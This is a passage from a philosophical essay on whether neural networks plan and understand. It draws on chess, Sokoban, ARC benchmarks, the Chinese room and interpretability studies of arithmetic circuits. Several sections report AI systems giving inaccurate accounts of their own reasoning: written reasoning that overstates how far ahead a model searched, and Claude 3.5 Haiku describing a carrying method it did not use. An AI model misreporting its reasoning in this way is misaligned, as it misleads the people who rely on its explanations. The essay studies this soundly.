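Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which Leela was likely to look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so in every position. Most of these puzzles begin with the sacrifice of a piece that the opponent captures, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important, and they could not establish why. Their evidence also concerns only the best line of play and doesn't show the network comparing it with others, whereas in Sokoban one can observe a network dropping one route in favour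 of another.

A later paper, *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), trained an image-generating model to draw only the next move on a chessboard. Probes predicted the opponent's reply and the player's following move more accurately from the model's internal activity than from a description of the board that included the right first move. But probes can't show whether the later moves help the model choose the first.

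*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the 2024 tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela's network has, in the paper's word, "forgotten", to determine whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead, so general expectations about what a good move looks like can override a correct calculation. The override resembles a habit that hides a goal-directed process, which Schulz and Scheuber hoped to expose by silencing the habit. If the paper is right, the network contains the reason for the better move but plays a different one.

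### Whether a plan is an intention

For Bratman, a plan is an intention only if it persists and constrains later choices. Leela's network can't meet that requirement, and neither could the 2018 grasping arm. The network takes in a position, produces a move and keeps nothing from one move to the next. If it later plays the second move it had represented, it does so because the new position also favours that move.

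The Sokoban network evidently depends on planning it has already done. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what its route channels had retained from the previous moment and let the network recompute them from the board. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%, even though the whole board was still in view. Doing the same to the other channels lowered the share by only 10.5%. There were more route channels (59 against 37), but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered it by 41.3%.

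The network also stores decisions for later. Sometimes two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. Certain channels then hold the second box's direction well in advance, and pass it to the channels for immediate moves once the first box has gone. A strong route also suppresses routes that conflict with it, much as an intention to fly to Lisbon rules out dinner at home. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, because without them a system with complex ways of choosing might produce one output that undermines the aim of another. Suppression between routes is a simple mechanism of this kind.

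Persistence in Bratman's sense requires more than storing a plan. Someone who has decided to go to Lisbon will usually go even if a slightly better offer turns up. The Sokoban network updates its routes before every move, so a stored route may last only because nothing has yet outweighed it. One could test this by letting the character set off along one route and then opening a gap in a wall that makes another route slightly quicker. A system that follows its best current estimate would switch, while a committed one might carry on. But carrying on could also result from activity that is slow to fade. The interventions by Bush and colleagues can't settle this because they blocked the short route again at every step, and it is unclear whether the long route would have lasted otherwise.

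*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that Bratman's standard is wrong for people as well. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. Each simulated future contains both the steps and the result, so a planner selects ends and means together. Choosing to get a drink and choosing how to move one's arm towards it can be part of the same simulation, at different levels of detail. On this view, there is no point at which an intention settles what to do and the planner starts deliberating about how to do it.

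It cites evidence from tasks in which a first choice affects which options come next. People's first choices change with the value of the later options and the chances of reaching them. This is good evidence that people simulate before choosing, but it is compatible with Bratman's view. His concern was what a decision does after someone makes it, and a short laboratory task leaves little time for a decision to persist or lapse. If the abstract is nevertheless right, people also lack a point at which deliberation ends, so lacking one does not set the Sokoban network apart from them. On Bratman's view, the network has plans that serve some of the functions of intentions but lack the commitment.

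### What written reasoning adds

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. When one writes that it will fetch the key first and then open the door, it seems to have both a plan and an answer to Anscombe's "Why?". The sentence stays in the model's input and can influence every later move, which a report given afterwards could not do. A written plan therefore persists more plainly than anything in the Sokoban network.

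A model can have information available without using it, as the activity at the line break showed. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the tree of moves and replies in language models' written reasoning about a game. It then fits models of decision-making to test how well these trees predict the moves the language models chose. It concludes that the language models do not act on deeper search. Their written reasoning can therefore make a choice look more far-sighted than it was, and a reader who took it as a record of the decision would credit the model with the wrong reason.

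Fitting a model's choices to its written reasoning is closer to probing than to intervening. A direct test would change one step in the reasoning, such as the verdict on a promising line of play, and let the model continue. If the move stayed the same, that step had no effect on it. If the move changed, the step had some influence, but the text might still leave out other things that mattered. In the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, a probe predicted the model's next move better than chance before the model had reasoned, and more accurately afterwards. This is consistent with reasoning that settles the move, but also with reasoning that partly follows a leaning the model already had.

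People leave things out of their explanations too, and we don't usually conclude that they had no reasons. If someone says she tipped a bottle over to get a better grip, we believe her partly because of what else she does. For example, she stops tipping bottles when we hand her wider tongs. We can trust a model's stated reasons in the same way if its behaviour changes when those reasons no longer apply, and if the change doesn't depend on the model having read about such cases.

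## Whether success at a task shows understanding

Suppose a person tips bottles over when using tongs, but stops when we hand her wider ones. She had a reason for tipping them, and she also seems to understand why it helped. We judge this by what she can do, without examining her brain. Some philosophers think that understanding is just a set of abilities. If they are right, the right kind of success would show that a machine understands, whatever happens inside it.

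### Understanding as an ability

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another person watches and suddenly says he can continue the series. The watcher may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or felt that the series was easy. Wittgenstein argued that none of these experiences is the understanding itself, since someone could think of a formula without knowing how to use it. We say the watcher has understood because, given what he has learned, he can carry on with 41 and 55.

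Wittgenstein also showed that a run of correct answers doesn't settle which rule someone is following. In his example, a pupil who has been taught to add 2 gets every number right up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" as well as they fit "add 2". The CoinRun agent's behavior in training likewise fit both "get the coin" and "go right", and only moving the coin revealed the difference.

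Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked the idea that an act is intelligent only if the person has thought about it first. Thinking can itself be clever or stupid, so each clever thought would need another clever thought before it, without end. He instead judged intelligence by how a person performs over time. One shot in the bull's-eye may be luck, so we watch the marksman's next shots and listen to the advice he gives his neighbour. Ryle also distinguished habit, which repeats the same performance, from skill, in which a person learns from each performance and does the next one differently.

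Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) gives a more specific list of what people can do if they understand why something is so. Suppose a mug tilts when someone lifts it by the handle, because most of its weight is off to one side. The table applies the six abilities on her list to this case, with the last two in one row, and shows how the 2018 grasping robot compares.

| Ability | In the case of the mug | The grasping robot |
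|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point about the weight | Cannot receive an explanation |
| Explain in one's own words | Say why the mug tilts | Cannot give one |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Expect a tilt on learning where the weight is | Estimates only whether a grasp will succeed |
| Do the same in a similar case | Expect a saucepan to tilt too | Estimates success well for new objects, but nothing else about them |
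| Supply the reason, in this case or a similar one | Infer from the tilt that the weight is off to one side | Has no output for this |

The robot may be very good at lifting mugs and still be unable to tell us or predict anything else about them. Some of these failures may only mean that the robot can't speak, since a baby couldn't explain anything either. To find out whether the robot understands anything about mugs, we would need tests that don't require speech.

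One such test is whether the robot can use an object in a way it never has before, as a person without a hammer might use a rock to drive in a nail. Loeb, in *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* (2022), suggests how a robot could do this. ("Affordance" is psychologists' term for what an object can be used for.) The robot would store what it felt each time it did something to an object, then search these records for whatever felt most like a hammer during the movements that matter for hammering. The search would turn up rocks, together with the grip that suits a rock, which differs from the grip for a hammer.

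Loeb's proposal goes well beyond the machine his group had built, which identified materials by stroking them and chose each stroke to narrow down the possibilities. It recognised samples of 117 materials with 95% accuracy, typically after five strokes. This skill involves handling objects, but not finding new uses for them.

Hills's list was meant for people, and it is hard to use as a test of whether machines understand. A chatbot can explain why a mug tilts if explaining only means producing suitable sentences. But if explaining also requires understanding, we would need to know whether the chatbot understands before we could count its sentences as an explanation.

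### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could produce all the right sentences without understanding any of them. He had in mind programs by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program would answer that he didn't, although the story never states this. The argument in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) goes roughly as follows:

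1. Suppose that a program answers questions about stories in Chinese as well as a native speaker does.
2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with the program written out in English, as rules for matching and copying symbols by their shapes.
3. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out the same answers that the program would have given.
4. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
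5. He has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle thought that machines could think, because he regarded brains as machines, but he denied that anything could think merely because it ran the right program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he also concluded, more broadly, that human minds are not information-processing systems of the same kind as computers.

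Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

If understanding is an ability, the man in Searle's Chinese room passes one test of it and fails another. If we ask him in English what the story was about, he has no idea, but if we ask him in Chinese, he gives an excellent answer. Searle takes the English reply as decisive. His critics can say that the man's body now supports two sets of abilities, one of which he can't access. This sounds absurd partly because we imagine a rule book of manageable size. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each word. At one multiplication a second, the man would need over 3,000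 years to produce a word, and our intuitions about whether such a process could involve understanding may be unreliable.

Another group of critics accepted that the room doesn't understand, but thought this was because it is cut off from the things its symbols stand for. The person in the room can produce the symbol for "hamburger" in the right places but could never pick out a hamburger from a tray. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes these critics' claim that a computer controlling a robot that sees, walks and handles things would have "genuine understanding and other mental states".

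Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself in the Chinese room, with the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's motors, but he does not know this. He is still only matching shapes, and understands no more than before. Searle added that the reply concedes his main point, because if cameras and motors matter, running a program is not enough for understanding.

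The same thought experiment works for the grasping robot. Searle would receive each camera image as a list of numbers, multiply them by the weights and send the result to the motors, without knowing whether the gripper was closing on a mug or a sponge. He could also do the training, using a formula to adjust the weights according to the 1 or 0 he received after each attempt. After 580,000 attempts, the weights would work very well, but he still wouldn't know that they had anything to do with objects. If step 4 is the right place to look for understanding, learning by trial and error makes no difference to the argument.

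### Whether contact with objects changes the argument

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad compared a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad agreed with Searle that such a system understands nothing. He proposed that some basic symbols must get their meaning from an ability, learned through the senses, to pick out the things they stand for. Other symbols can then get their meaning from combinations of these, as "zebra" might from "horse" and "stripes".

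Harnad also thought that a robot escapes Searle's argument at step 5. A camera physically turns light into electrical signals, and no amount of symbol matching does that. So a man at a desk inside the robot isn't doing everything the robot does, and his ignorance shows only that one of its parts doesn't understand. This seems right, but it only removes a reason for denying that the robot understands. Thermostats have sensors too, so a defender of Searle can fairly ask why a camera should give the robot understanding.

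Learning from contact with objects has a clearer effect on what a system's internal states are about. The symbols in Searle's room are about hamburgers only because Chinese speakers use them that way. On Dretske's account, the grasping robot's states can come to represent bottles through its own practice, without anyone outside having to interpret them. This doesn't settle how much the robot can do with those states.

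A system that learns only from text, by contrast, can discuss mugs at length but has never handled one. Some evidence suggests that text contains more information about the world than writers on grounding expected. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2021 finding that text-only models arrange colour words internally much as people perceive colours, with similar colours close together. A person blind from birth can also learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. Harnad could answer that a blind person has other senses, so her colour words are grounded in words she learned through touch and hearing.

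Language models without contact with the world and robots without language are no longer typical. Many language models now take images as input, and newer robots follow written instructions. If such a robot can fetch a mug, explain why it carried the mug upright, and put a lid on it before a bumpy ride, a critic can no longer object that it lacks language or contact with the world. Searle's argument would still apply in full, because it doesn't depend on how well the robot performs.

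### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Someone who rejects Searle's argument can still doubt that a particular success shows understanding. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, who relaxed slightly without meaning to when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

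*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, a 2019 paper by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, examined an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs. Many of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source, and the classifier had learned to rely on it, a kind of solution researchers call a shortcut. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. The usual test had failed to reveal the shortcut because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures.

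More capable systems take shortcuts too. In 2019, François Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave three models of that year 480 simpler puzzles of this kind and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

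OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the idea behind the puzzle. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got it right by finding the rarest colours, sorting them by the numbers that encoded them, and taking the second. That rule would fail if the colours had different numbers.

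For people, the corresponding figure was about 7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw coloured pictures while the models read grids of numbers, which allow shortcuts that the pictures don't. The researchers also couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. Still, the result is good evidence that o3's score overstated how often it had found the intended idea.

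When the models worked from pictures, their accuracy could instead understate their grasp of the rules. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could get a puzzle wrong even when they had grasped its rule.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

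A teacher will usually assume that a student who can define a haiku correctly can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, which the paper calls a "keystone", can therefore rule out every mistake that people make. A machine could answer the same questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

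"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model gave a correct definition, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

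| Task after a correct definition | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to get their published rate for judging examples, so that guessing would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues that this inflates the results. But the post halves all three published rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only that one.

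Its stronger objections are that the study has no human comparison group and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes the study reports, but those mistakes are selected examples. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition, and later success was only slightly more likely under it. This answers the worry that a definition alone is too easy, but it doesn't show how often people who pass the same keystone go on to fail.

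A further experiment asked each model to produce an example of a concept and later, in a separate conversation, to say whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. A consistent model may still be wrong about a concept such as slant rhyme, but it has something one could call its own idea of it.

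*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same approach to ARC, testing five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 400 puzzles, the models had to solve the puzzle in the ordinary way and complete five further tasks: write a program for the rule, judge five pairs of grids, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. These tasks resemble Hills's abilities, and all except the program need hardly any words. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new, previously unpublished puzzles, they passed all five on only 1% to 8%.

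Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The real models did better than this kind of calculation predicts, because the same puzzles tended to be easy or hard for them in every task.

A smaller experiment tested whether failures came from a missing ability or from unreliability. It used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five different tasks once, and in 20.2% of trials when given a single type of task five times. So most of the failures would have occurred without varying the tasks. GPT-5.4 seems to have had the abilities but applied them inconsistently, at least at the low reasoning effort used in the study.

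The researchers also report that when a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another task, the two agreed only 21% of the time. They regard this as the model contradicting its own rule. A low figure is unsurprising, though, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a program that gives the right one. As in the 2025 study, nobody measured how people do on all five tasks, and many people who can solve an ARC puzzle couldn't write a program to solve it.

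### Failures that did not last

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* says this prediction "famously failed", because judges in a 2000 competition were right every time. But *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

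Progress on ARC was faster. The best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the puzzles, and soon afterwards an early version of o3 solved between 76% and 88% of a similar set. By 2026, programs could solve nearly all of the original puzzles. Anyone who had argued in 2023 that machines don't understand because they can't solve ARC would have had to withdraw the argument or find another test.

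The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves.

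| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Score with reasoning effort set to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | 35.2% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, compressed when it gets long | 99.9% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than at full effort in the first. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol got its 7.8% in the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed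 all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

Both scores measure a network together with a memory, much as critics of the Chinese room argument wanted to credit the whole room and not the man. If the adapter contained the rules of the games, it would have done the understanding for the model, or at least its author would have. But it contains nothing about the games and only stores what the model has already worked out. A person who forgot everything between moves and had to rely on notes would also do badly, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't understand the rules. So 99.9% seems the better measure of what Astra can work out, while 62.7% seems better for comparing it with other companies' models, which is what ARC Prize uses it for.

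At its maximum reasoning effort in the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. A player who tried everything until something worked would need far more actions. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where things were, what each control did and which steps came next. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs that predicted the state of a game and checked the prediction against what happened.

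This is much closer to Hills's list than anything the grasping robot did, because it involves predicting and adapting to cases nobody had prepared Astra for. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Completing a level is also only one way to use a rule. ARC Prize's scores don't measure whether Astra could spot an illegal move in someone else's game or tell a beginner what would change if a wall became a door.

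### What pattern of success would be enough

How a system's successes are distributed can matter more than how many there are. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with about three in earlier sets. The best of the freely downloadable models they tested got an average of 63.5% of the grids right. With that average, a solver that either completely grasped or completely missed each rule would get all ten grids right in about 63% of the puzzles, while one whose mistakes fell at random would do so in about 1%. The best model did so in just under 24%. It was therefore neither guessing nor applying rules it had fully mastered, though some of its mistakes may be slips in copying large grids.

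*Agentic Large Language Models* takes a similar view of language: models have an understanding in use that is real but uneven and tied to the statistics of their training data. Even models that reason at length do better on some tasks when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. A person who understands a procedure may also find familiar examples easier, but the more a system's success depends on something irrelevant to the task, the weaker the case that it understands the task.

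To show persuasively that a mug-lifting robot understands what it is doing, we would have to test much more than lifting. We might give it a wider gripper, or a full mug after it had practised with empty ones, and see whether it adjusted before spilling anything. We might ask it to carry water without a mug, and see whether it chose a bowl over a sieve. We would change the colour of the mug and the lighting, which shouldn't matter, and repeat each test often enough to distinguish understanding from luck. Its mistakes would be evidence too. If it wrongly took a mug with a hole for a sound one, we would expect its mistakes about pouring, carrying and storing to be consistent with that belief.

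On an ability account, a robot with such a record understands mugs to the extent that the record shows. Searle would not accept any record as enough, because he assumes that the room answers perfectly and still denies that it understands. Ned Block gave a different reason for doubt in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply. It would pass any test of conversation within that length, but hardly anyone thinks it would understand what it said.

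Block's machine could not exist, because the number of possible conversations far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A real system has to handle most new cases with something much smaller than a list of them, so success on a wide range of new cases is good evidence that the system has picked up some of the regularities that connect them. It is weaker evidence about which regularities the system has picked up, as the horse pictures showed.

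## Looking inside trained networks for understanding

The horse classifier scored highly while relying on a tag in the pictures, which researchers discovered only by examining how it classified them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of examination can also provide evidence that a system understands. They start from the view, shared by many philosophers, that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts are connected. They then propose three structures inside a language model that could connect those parts: features, connections between features, and circuits.

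### Features and connections

A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for something. At any moment the activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it responded most strongly only when the input concerned that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote, as well as responding to what it was given.

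Connections let one feature raise or lower the activity of another. A connection from a Michael Jordan feature to a basketball feature allows a model to complete a sentence about the sport he plays. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a procedure, such as addition, so it can handle cases the network has not stored. Beckmann and Queloz associate features with understanding concepts, connections with understanding facts, and circuits with understanding principles.

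A library catalogue also files different names for a bridge under one heading and links Jordan to basketball, but nobody thinks it understands bridges or basketball. Features and connections are more impressive when a model uses several in a row to work something out. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an example from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its first choice was visual disturbances and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

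The researchers tested whether the model went straight from the words in the prompt to words that often appear near them in medical texts. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation using features, which were mostly inactive and tended to stand for one thing each, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. The main route ran from the symptoms in the prompt through features for preeclampsia to its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model recommended asking about decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

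This is good evidence that the model identified the disease on the way to its answer, at least in this one case, though the second network only approximates the first. It is weaker evidence that the model understood the disease. A student who had memorised a list of symptoms for each disease could take the same two steps, from symptoms to a name and from the name to more symptoms, without knowing why preeclampsia affects eyesight.

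### A network that learned to add on a circle

The clearest example of a circuit comes from a much simpler task, modular addition. It works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten is three because the count starts again at twelve. Any number can take the place of twelve. With 113, 110 + 5 gives 115, which is 2 more than 113, so the answer is 2.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 6 comes after 5. It soon gave the right answer for nearly all the training pairs but kept failing on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised a table. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues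 described this delayed improvement, known as "grokking", in 2022.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On the simplest circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees, so 110 lies at 350.4 degrees and 5 at 15.9 degrees. Their sum is 366.4 degrees, the same direction as 6.4 degrees, where 2 lies. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the start.

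The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, and can combine them using rules from trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then turns the resulting direction back into a number by giving each possible answer a score, which is highest when the answer's angle matches the sum's. If the score is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 on the simplest circle. But 3 scores 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could make the network choose 3.

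The network therefore uses several circles, on which the same step of 1 makes turns of different sizes. Suppose that on a second circle each step is 20 times as large, about 63.7 degrees. (A trained network arrives at its own step sizes.)

| Possible answer to 110 + 5 | Score on the slow circle | Score on the fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
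| 8 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 19 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The fast circle easily separates 2 from 3 but barely separates 2 from 19, which are well apart on the slow circle. On either circle alone, the best wrong answer scores less than 0.002 below the correct one. When the scores from both circles are added, the best wrong answers, such as 8, score 0.13 below it. Adding more circles can widen this gap, because the correct answer scores highest on every circle, while the wrong answers that score well tend to differ from circle to circle.

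Nanda and colleagues also tracked how this procedure developed during training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the components for its main circles, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the sudden improvement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general procedure was already forming, but the memorised answers interfered with it until training removed them. A behavioural test given shortly before the improvement would have missed a procedure that was largely in place.

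Training removed the memorised answers because it included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours a compact procedure over thousands of stored answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation of grokking in which the two solutions compete. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when researchers train it further on too few examples.

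Even perfect accuracy doesn't show which general procedure a network uses. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), networks learn to do modular addition using either the "Clock" procedure, which adds angles as described here, or a less familiar one called the "Pizza".

Freeborn considers the network a clear case of understanding because it is "correct for the right kind of reason". He adds that it has no general grasp of arithmetic. A person who understood modular addition could say what would change if the count restarted at 100 instead of 113. The network has no input for such a question, and its circles are specific to 113.

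### One adder for several subjects

A general adder is more surprising in a model trained on ordinary text than in a network trained only on modular addition, which has little else to learn. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found one in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta. To work out which month comes eight months after June, Llama converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons, the small units that make up a layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Earlier work had shown that such models represent the months on a circle with twelve positions, so one would expect Llama to find the month by turning that circle.

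These neurons also work with circles, but the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. The model needs several of these circles.

| Number | Angle on the circle of period 5 | Angle on the circle of period 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 288° | 72° |
| 9 | 288° | 162° |
| 13 | 216° | 234° |
| **14** | **288°** | **252°** |
| 19 | 288° | 342° |

On the circle of period 5, the answer 14 is indistinguishable from 4, 9 or 19. The circle of period 20 gives each number from 0 to 19 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 18 degrees apart. They are 72 degrees apart on the circle of period 5, which makes it better at ruling out 13 and 15. Feucht and colleagues confirmed that short periods help rule out neighbouring numbers. When they disabled just two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring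 number.

The 28 neurons are about 0.2% of those in their part of the layer. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in that part reduced it only to 86%. Copying activity from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months made the model answer "February". Copying activity from a question about six months after August into a sum made the model complete the sum with 14, or sometimes 114. These results would be hard to explain if the model had memorised months and sums separately.

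The model often fails after it has done the addition. When it answered a question about months incorrectly, the copied activity still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for the question of what comes twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts a sum into a month. They also found that it couldn't reliably do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, even though it can often answer similar questions about months, such as which month comes eight months after June.

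### Several routes to the same answer

Most of the mechanisms researchers find in language models are less tidy. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, and another works out from the last digits that it ends in 5. Neither pathway can do the sum alone, but together they give 95. This works only if the estimate is within 5 of the answer, because otherwise a different number ending in 5 would be closer. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its output describes the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying, which it had not used.

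Queloz and Beckmann also cite Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers looked for a small set of connections, or circuit, that could perform a task with all the other connections switched off. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches found several circuits with little overlap, each of which could do the task, and no single connection was essential. This result doesn't show how much each circuit contributes when all of them are running.

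A mechanism can look more or less like patchwork depending on how closely one examines it. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a limited range or pattern of numbers. Freeborn takes this as evidence that the models have learned only part of arithmetic. But the 28 neurons in Llama also respond to separate patterns, and together they form a general adder. Narrow rules can therefore amount to a general procedure, but only if they cover the whole subject and combine correctly.

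In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where a planet would go next, but apparently did not learn Newton's law of gravitation, which governs those paths. They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. The formula was not Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

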